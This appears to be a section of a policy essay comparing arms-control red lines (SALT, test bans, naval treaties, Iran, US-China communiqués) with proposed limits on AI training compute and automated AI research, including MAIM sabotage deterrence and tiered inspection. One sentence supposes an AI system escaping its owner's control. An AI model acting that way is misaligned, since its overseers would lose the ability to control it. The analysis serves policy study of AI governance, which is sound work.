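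The most promising change would leave the treaty's wording as it is. Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers install instruments at each other's laboratories to measure the neutrons from subcritical experiments, which would show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency suggested something similar in 2023. These measurements would give governments an agreed way to test whether an experiment complied, which would serve much of the purpose of a definition.

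### "Acknowledge" in the US–China communiqués

When the United States and China wrote the Shanghai Communiqué in 1972, they knew they disagreed about Taiwan. China claimed the island, while the United States had a defence treaty with the government there. In the communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. With this verb, the United States reported a Chinese belief without endorsing it. The Chinese text used *renshi dao*, which means roughly "is aware".

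The communiqué that established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979 kept the English verb "acknowledge", but its Chinese text used *chengren*, the normal word for "recognize". The Chinese text also used *chengren* where the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China, so it has one verb where the English has two with different force. American senators asked about this within weeks, and Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, answered that the United States regarded the English text as binding.

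This wording let the two governments open embassies and trade for decades without settling the question of Taiwan. They also have the same argument over every American arms sale to the island, with Beijing accusing Washington of breaking a promise and Washington replying that it never made one.

The communiqués could have two meanings partly because nobody had to decide which verb was right in a particular case. An agreed limit on AI would be different, since companies and officials would have to consult it whenever somebody planned a large training run.

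### Human control of nuclear weapons

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, each government published its own account. Both accounts record that the leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither explains who the human must be or what control requires.

A machine that launched missiles by itself would clearly break the commitment, but other cases are harder to judge. Suppose an AI warning system reports an attack and recommends a reply, and a president with a few minutes to decide approves it. A human has made the decision, but on evidence he could not check. Or suppose leaders authorize a few officers in advance to launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the capital is lost. The Soviet Union built roughly this kind of system, known as Perimeter, in the 1980s. The officers in its bunker were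 human, so the Lima wording arguably permits it.

This looks more like ordinary vagueness than constructive ambiguity, since neither government has publicly disputed any such case with the other. The vagueness does little harm as long as neither wants a machine to make the launch decision. It would do more harm if they applied the same words to missile defence, where the American and Chinese glossaries differ over what human control requires.

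### The case for precision

The argument for exact red lines has three premises:

1. A rival must know where the line is in order to stay on the right side of it.
2. The state making the threat must be able to detect a crossing, or its threat is empty.
3. If the line is uncertain, a state may attack work that its rival thought was allowed, or tolerate work that it should have stopped.

The first premise is true of the central case, but a rival can often tolerate some doubt about borderline cases. The second supports a line that outsiders can observe, and an exact line isn't always observable. The zero-yield standard for nuclear tests, for example, is fairly exact, yet nobody outside a laboratory can see whether the smallest experiments meet it. AI has the same problem, and Arnold adds that a state could make it worse by spreading false information that makes its progress look slower than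 it is.

The third premise is the strongest. In the SS-19 dispute, ambiguity led to years of accusations, and Arnold describes how the consequences could be worse with AI. A government with incomplete evidence that its rival is close to a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack at once. If it expects that waiting too long would leave it permanently dominated, attacking may seem the better choice. Its rival can follow the same reasoning, so each has a motive to strike first. He therefore wants states to set clear thresholds for action and track more signs of progress. A clear threshold would not remove the fear, but it would give a government a reason to wait while its rival was plainly below it.

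### The case for ambiguity

Defenders of open wording answer that states may be unable to agree on anything more exact. The communiqués are good evidence for this, since the United States and China would not have agreed in 1972 on any sentence that settled Taiwan's status.

But negotiators can sometimes break a deadlock without making the text ambiguous. During the test-ban talks, China wanted to keep the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions. The final treaty bans them outright, but any member may ask the first review conference to consider allowing them, and a change would need consensus. This gave China a way to reopen the question while keeping the ban clear in the meantime. States that could not agree on a permanent ban on fully automated AI research could similarly adopt a clear ban with a date for reconsidering it.

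A second argument for broad wording is that it lasts longer as technology changes. "Any other nuclear explosion" covers devices that nobody had invented in 1996, whereas a list of forbidden designs would have needed constant additions. But without a commission or some agreed measurement, each government applies broad words as it likes.

The third argument is that ambiguity discourages probing, because a state that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it, while one that is unsure has to leave a margin. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this argument in their defence of MAIM.

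### The red-line debate over MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need an exact line announced in advance. They would combine precise red lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication. States would begin with a loosely worded line, such as one against an intelligence recursion, and clarify it in talks as particular developments came up. If the talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

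Their first analogy is the American threat to answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody outside Washington knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid.

This suggests that a vague line can deter the extreme case, though rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid, including fear of an ordinary war. The line did not keep them out of sensitive networks. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. A blackout is also easy to notice, whereas a company could automate its research without outsiders noticing.

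Wildeford and his co-author, Oscar Delaney, cite the same American threat as an argument against MAIM. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering a cyberattack to sabotage an American AI project would have to wonder whether its attack would qualify. The ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja admire could therefore discourage the sabotage on which their proposal depends.

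Hendrycks and Khoja's second analogy is the law. Legislators deliberately use loose terms such as "reasonable", and these still constrain people. Tax law, they say, does without such terms and is fragile. They overstate the contrast, since American tax law lets companies deduct a "reasonable allowance" for salaries, but they are right that exact rules encourage people to look for loopholes.

The larger difficulty is that "reasonable" works because courts decide what it means. A judge hears both sides, and the ruling guides everyone who faces a similar case. Rival states have no such court, so a state that felt threatened would decide for itself whether its rival had gone too far and then carry out the punishment.

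Sabotage would also be a poor way to show a rival where a line is. The early steps that Hendrycks and colleagues describe include degraded training runs and failing chips, which a developer could mistake for ordinary faults. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can tell who was responsible. That may be true, but a developer that knows only that something broke doesn't learn which project was unacceptable.

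Clarifying a line through talks also takes time. Hendrycks and Khoja report an argument by David Abecassis of MIRI that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that if it were faster, states could choose earlier red lines with wider safety margins. The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on a forecast. But an earlier line would be closer to AI companies' everyday work, so states would have to define it more precisely to avoid false alarms.

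Some critics doubt that the threat is strong enough for its wording to matter much. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that governments today see training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state has little reason to give up its AI programme, because it would lose about as much as if a rival destroyed the programme. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still steer a determined rival towards less risky methods and make it spend resources on protecting itself.

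### A worked example

In a simple model, the value of a vague line depends on the strength of the threat. Suppose a rival gains 1 for each unit of AI activity up to 130 units, and nothing for any activity beyond that. If it crosses the other state's line, it keeps these gains but loses L.

If the rival knows the line is at 100, it can stop there and gain 100, or carry on to 130 and end up with 130 − L, which is 70 when L is 60 and 95 when L is 35. So it stops at 100 in both cases.

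Now suppose the rival knows only that the line lies between 80 and 120, with every point equally likely. Stopping at 80 is safe and gives it 80. Each extra unit up to 120 adds 1 to its gains and 1/40 to the chance of crossing the line, which raises the expected loss by L/40.

- When L is 60, each extra unit costs 1.5 on average, which is more than it brings in. Going all the way to 130 gives only 70. The rival stops at 80.
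- When L is 35, each extra unit costs 0.875, which is less than it brings in. The rival goes to 130 and ends up with 95.

The same reasoning gives the result for any L:

| Loss for crossing the line (L) | Known line at 100 | Line anywhere from 80 to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Goes to 130 | Goes to 130 |
| Between 30 and 50 | Stops at 100 | Goes to 130 |
| Above 50 | Stops at 100 | Stops at 80 |

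A vague line therefore adds a safety margin if the threat is severe, but a moderate threat that would work with a known line fails with a vague one. If MAIM's critics are right that sabotage would only delay a project, the threat could well be moderate.

The example assumes that the rival knows L and its own gains, chooses once, and cares only about the average result. It also assumes that the rival suffers the full loss whenever it crosses the line, however far it goes. A cautious rival would be easier to deter with a vague line than the table suggests, while poor detection would make deterrence harder. If the other state notices only 60 percent of crossings, a loss of 60 averages 36 (0.6 × 60). The rival still stops at 100 if the line is known, but a vague line no longer restrains it at all. Arnold's doubts about observation are therefore a stronger objection to a vague line than to a known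 one.

Talks can help by narrowing the range, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. If the rival learns that the line is between 97 and 103, even a loss of 35 is enough to deter it, because it would get 97 by stopping there and only 95 by carrying on.

Even a deliberately vague threat works only if both governments understand its central term the same way, because the rival's range has to contain the real line. Suppose American officials have 100 in mind, but Chinese officials understand the forbidden activity differently and place the line between 110 and 130. With L at 60, the Chinese would stop at 110 to be safe, and the United States would sabotage a project whose owners were trying to comply.

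## Whether a shared threshold legitimizes what lies below it

In the worked example, a rival that faced a severe threat stopped at 80 units of AI activity when it could only guess where the line was, but went to 100 once it knew. Critics of arms control generalize from this effect, arguing that an agreed limit forbids the worst activities and legitimizes the rest. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, calls the activities that a treaty allows "green lights". If the United States and China banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, they would also be telling every developer that a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ was acceptable.

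The objection has four premises:

1. Governments read a line as permission for whatever lies below it.
2. Rivals therefore move up to it.
3. What they do there is dangerous.
4. Without the line, they would have held back more.

A shared threshold makes matters worse only if all four premises are true. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear and naval treaties, and critics usually say the least about the last premise.

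### Permission

In January 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive line in the Pacific that ran through Japan and the Philippines and left out South Korea. North Korea invaded five months later, and Acheson's opponents blamed the speech. Soviet records made public in the 1990s suggest that Stalin approved the invasion for several reasons, including the communist victory in China, so nobody can say how much the line mattered.

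The Carnegie Endowment (2012) saw a similar risk in American policy on Iran. By naming enrichment above 90 percent, the usual level for weapons, as unacceptable, officials gave the impression that they would tolerate other sensitive work, such as designing a warhead.

Washington drew both of these lines alone. A shared threshold gives firmer permission for what lies below it, because the government that wants to complain has signed it. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a hostile study from a conservative think tank, describes how the State Department had to tell the Senate that the SS-19's size did not violate SALT I, because Moscow had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile.

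Permission on paper doesn't guarantee that a rival will tolerate the activity. Iran holds that the NPT entitles it to enrich uranium, and Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, although it had not built a weapon. (The IAEA's board had just found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, so it was not clearly within the rules either.)

### Moving up to the line

Critics' favourite example is warheads. SALT I froze launchers but did not limit warheads, so both sides could put MIRVs on their missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Norris and Cochran (1990), in *Making A Virtue of Necessity*, put the two arsenals at about 23,300 strategic warheads in 1990, over 13,000 more than when the governments signed SALT I in 1972. Missile launchers and bombers, which SALT II did limit, fell from the 4,787 declared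 in 1979 to about 4,300 in 1990.

The Pentagon published lower figures, partly because the true number of bombs on its aircraft would have revealed too much about its war plans. Those figures, reprinted in Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997), show Soviet warheads rising from 5,000 to 7,000 in the two years from January 1979, around the signing of SALT II, while the American total stayed near 9,000.

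The Soviet Union also tested the limits of the definitions. SALT I allowed it 62 modern missile submarines. By 1978 it had 64 afloat, according to the Heritage Foundation, and the Carter administration accepted that the extra two did not yet count because they had not begun sea trials. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022), President Reagan accused Moscow of building a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25, when SALT II allowed only one. Moscow replied that the missile was only a modernized SS-13. The American navy similarly proposed during the START talks to leave up to 72 submarine launchers out of the count because some boats are always in overhaul.

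The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clearer case, because its effect is visible in ship designs. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but for cruisers it limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, and not the number built. Most cruisers that navies had built during and just after the First World War displaced less than 8,000 tons and carried smaller guns. Within a few years of the treaty, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy were all building "treaty cruisers" of about 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns. Italy's Zara class exceeded the limit, displacing more than 11,000 tons.

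The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They began observing the limit in 1976 and kept testing below it for more than a decade. Seismologists found that the largest Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan clustered near the limit. American designers developed warheads of roughly 300 and 475 kilotons in those years by testing them at reduced yield.

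Iran has come close to several kinds of red lines. In September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it at the point where Iran would have enough 20-percent-enriched uranium to finish a weapon quickly, which analysts put at about 240 kilograms. Iran kept enriching, but it turned part of the output into material for reactor fuel and kept its stock below that amount. Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, had already noted that the regime proceeded carefully despite its bluster.

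In AI, the best evidence concerns chips. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with chip-to-chip connections of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks, Nvidia was selling a version of its A100 chip in China with the same computing speed but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same with the H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the resulting H800s. However, one government imposed this limit on another's purchases, and a company rather than a state moved up to it.

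It is much harder to tell whether developers size training runs to stay under legal thresholds. If they did, one would expect totals to cluster just below 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's figure, or 10²⁶, California's. But leading developers seldom publish their totals, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, so an observer could miss a cluster or see one that isn't there. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both appear to fall below the EU's line, but smaller models are also cheaper to train and run, so developers have a reason to build them regardless of the threshold.

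Developers have moved effort from pre-training to post-training, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. Commercial motives explain this better than an attempt to hide compute, though a suspicious rival could see it that way. Reinforcement learning was improving models quickly, and developers gain no legal advantage from the shift because the EU and California both count reinforcement learning towards total training compute. An agreement that limited only pre-training would create that advantage.

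### Thin slices

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling described how an opponent can get past a line without seeming to cross it. His example is a parent who tells a child to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this salami tactics. Schelling thought it works best where an activity increases gradually, with no sharp break between minor and serious offences.

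Laboratories automate AI research gradually. A laboratory could move one task a month from supervised to unsupervised agents, and no single month would look like the start of an intelligence recursion. Some existing rules are also easy to avoid by splitting a large change into smaller ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If three companies each added 30 percent, the total would nearly double (1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9), but none of them would take on those duties.

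Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studied the fait accompli, a bolder tactic in which a state takes something outright and leaves its opponent to choose between accepting the loss and starting a fight. He collected every case since 1918 in which a state seized territory this way, and found that states gained land by fait accompli far more often than by threats. He also found that two-thirds of the seizures targeted a grey area, meaning an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. His later published count was 112 seizures from 1918 to 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018).

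Altman argues that red lines invite faits accomplis if they have any of four weaknesses, and AI offers an example of each.

| Weakness | What it means | Arms control example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Nothing changes at the line itself | 150 kilotons | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Imprecise | The parties can dispute where it runs | "Heavy" missiles in SALT I | "Minimal" human oversight |
| Incomplete | Another route leads to the same result | Launchers limited, warheads free | Pre-training limited, post-training free |
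| Unverifiable | Nobody can see a crossing | The smallest nuclear tests | Who decided on an experiment |

His findings support the objection less than they seem to. States mostly seized land where the line was unclear, which is a reason to draw clearer lines. The two-thirds figure also doesn't count the grey areas that nobody seized. And land is an imperfect comparison, because a government soon notices that it has lost an island but may not notice that a rival's laboratory no longer needs human researchers.

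Only a handful of states since 1918 have taken a neighbour's territory slice by slice, as Germany did in the 1930s. Single small grabs are more common. Altman's 2026 book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), he finds that large conquests have become less common while small seizures have persisted, and that miscalculated small seizures have started many of the wars since 1945. For example, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 without expecting Britain to retake them by force.

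### How dangerous the permitted zone is

The danger below a threshold depends partly on what the threshold counts. A 10,000-ton cruiser could threaten a rival's trade but not its survival. The growth of Soviet warheads caused much more alarm. American hawks feared that by the early 1980s the Soviet Union would have enough of them to destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike. The United States responded with a large military buildup, as *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts.

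Lebovic thinks the numbers could never have settled whether that fear was justified, because the disagreement was about what Soviet leaders wanted and how much risk they would accept. The hawks relaxed once Moscow agreed to on-site inspections in 1987 and deep cuts in 1991, though the structure of the Soviet force had not changed much. On this view, the danger of a permitted activity depends on the state that carries it out. This is only partly true of AI, because a system could escape its owner's control whatever the owner intended.

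Work below the threshold comes closer to what is forbidden in uranium enrichment than in any other case. By December 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 percent. Brewer and Miller (2021) estimated in *A Redline for Iran?* that it could probably make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about a month. They thought a missile warhead would take another year or two, but that this work would be harder to detect because inspectors don't track it. In 2024 American intelligence reported that Iran had taken further steps that "better position" it to build a device. Noronha (2024) used the report to call for a new red line in *Blocking the Breakout*, a paper for an advocacy group that favours a hard line on Iran.

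A compute limit has a weakness that none of these lines had. A missile silo is as dangerous one year as the next, but training methods improve, so training runs below the limit become more dangerous even if no developer uses more compute.

### What rivals did without a line

An agreed line can increase an activity only if the rival would otherwise have stopped short of that line. In the worked example, this was the case only when the threat was severe. Supporting the objection therefore requires evidence that rivals were already holding back. The table compares five activities with and without an agreed line.

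| Activity | Without the line | With the line | Likely effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet land-based missiles | About 200 new ones a year before 1972 | No new silos | Lower |
| Strategic warheads | Both sides heading for MIRVs | Over 13,000 more by 1990 | Unclear |
| Cruisers | Mostly under 8,000 tons | About 10,000 tons | Probably higher |
| Underground nuclear tests | Up to nearly 5 megatons | About 150 kilotons | Lower |
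| Iranian enrichment | Up to 60 percent from 2021 | 3.67 percent under the 2015 nuclear deal | Lower |

Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I talks, and Soviet submarine launchers quadrupled, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. The United States had not added a strategic missile since 1967, but its restraint had not led the Soviet Union to hold back. At 200 a year, the Soviet Union would have built another 1,000 land-based missiles during the agreement's five-year term, though that is an upper guess because the programme might have slowed even without the agreement.

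The objection usually rests on warheads, but the arms race in warheads was under way before there was any line to legitimize it. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the United States developed deployable MIRVs (missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads) while the opening of the talks was delayed from 1968 to 1969, about five years before the Soviet Union did. Norris and Cochran add that negotiators set the launcher limits "largely to accommodate future programs". If so, the limits reflected existing plans more than they changed them. Freezing launchers may have made extra warheads more attractive, as the main way left to expand, but putting several on one missile was also cheaper than building several missiles. The agreement did disappoint its American backers. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* judged that they had been wrong to think it might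 break the Soviet momentum.

Cruisers are the best case for the objection. The negotiators set the limit at 10,000 tons partly because Britain already had a few ships close to that size. That became the standard size, since a navy that built smaller ships risked meeting larger ones. But cruisers would probably have grown somewhat without a treaty, because other navies were already planning to match the British ships. The treaty also stopped a battleship race that would have cost far more.

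Iran kept to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal for a year after President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, then exceeded them step by step. Brewer and Miller blame the American withdrawal for how far Iran's programme had advanced by 2021. The case is imperfect evidence of what happens when a shared limit collapses, because Trump also restored sanctions, which gave Iran a reason to retaliate.

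So far this section has compared an agreed threshold with none, but some critics compare it with a stricter agreement. Many governments wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1974 and thought the 150-kiloton limit gave the superpowers cover to continue testing. The complete ban came 22 years later. The limit may have delayed it by making testing respectable, or the superpowers might have refused a complete ban in 1974 anyway.

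AI developers are not holding back on compute for fear of what a rival state might do. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a ban at that level would reduce activity. The effect of a limit on automated research is less certain. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026 because of its own safety concerns, with no treaty requiring it. A company under commercial pressure could cite a looser international limit to justify dropping its own stricter rules. The objection seems most likely to hold for AI in cases like this, and drafters could reduce the risk by stating that the limit is a ceiling and doesn't replace national or company rules.

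### Replies

Supporters of limits accept that a line gives permission, and argue that it must. Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person no reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way. The permitted zone also persuades governments to sign. Norris and Cochran described the draft START treaty as "arms control without pain or sacrifice" because nearly every weapon then in development could go ahead, and most of the weapons to be scrapped were due for retirement anyway. Minuteman II missiles, for example, had entered service in the late 1960s with an expected life of about thirty years. Without such concessions there might have been no treaty, which counters the claim that rivals would have held back more without a line. But the permitted work is no safer as a result, and limits that are easier to accept are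 likely to change less.

Another reply is that an agreed line makes it easier to justify a response when somebody crosses it. Singh argued in 2012 that red lines for Iran would help diplomacy and prevent a war rather than cause one. This answers the fear that rivals who move up to the line will carry on past it. But the same line makes it harder to justify a response to activity below it, as the Americans found with the SS-19. Having a justification also doesn't ensure that a state will respond. In a presentation published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" against faits accomplis and often prefers tripwires. The small Western garrisons in Berlin were a tripwire, because Soviet troops could not have taken the city without fighting them.

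Resident inspectors could do a similar job for AI, though nobody would have to fight them. A government that wanted to exceed a limit at an inspected site would first have to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would be public. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, and despite that warning, other states did not stop it from testing a bomb less than four years later.

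Tiers address the idea that anything below the line is approved. A treaty can attach some duty to an activity long before it bans it. In 1990 the superpowers added a protocol to the 150-kiloton treaty under which each could send inspectors to tests planned above 35 kilotons and measure the yield on site above 50. An AI agreement might use steps like these, with illustrative numbers:

| Total training compute | What the developer's government owes its rival |
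|---|---|
| Below 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Notice before the run starts |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Notice, and access for inspectors |
| Above 10²⁶ | A ban on such runs |

A run of 9 × 10²⁵ would attract no attention under a single line at 10²⁶, but with tiers, inspectors would be at the site. Lebovic reports that the political scientist Jacques Hymans favours the nuclear test as the line that matters. Hymans argues that earlier thresholds make a state look guilty before it has decided to build a bomb, which gives it a reason to go ahead. Notification also avoids this problem, because filing a notice is not an admission of wrongdoing.

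Each step would still be a minor threshold, and a developer that disliked inspectors might size its runs at 9.9 × 10²⁴. That evasion would be easier for the rival to tolerate. A harder problem is that a rival learns from the notices where the important projects are, which under MAIM gives it a list of targets. Tiers also require an agreed quantity to divide up, and there is none for automated research.

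Review clauses let states change a threshold as the activity it permits grows more dangerous. The naval powers changed theirs in 1930, after eight years and a failed conference in Geneva, when a treaty signed in London capped the number of cruisers with eight-inch guns. Japan then built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns, which fell outside the cap, and fitted eight-inch guns once the treaties had lapsed. Within a year, the American government closed the gap in its export rules that Nvidia had used, but it could rewrite those rules on its own.

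Lowering a compute limit also makes it harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, while inspectors can still check monitored chips at any limit. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Two governments that expect to lower the limit later would therefore benefit from tracking chips while it is still high.
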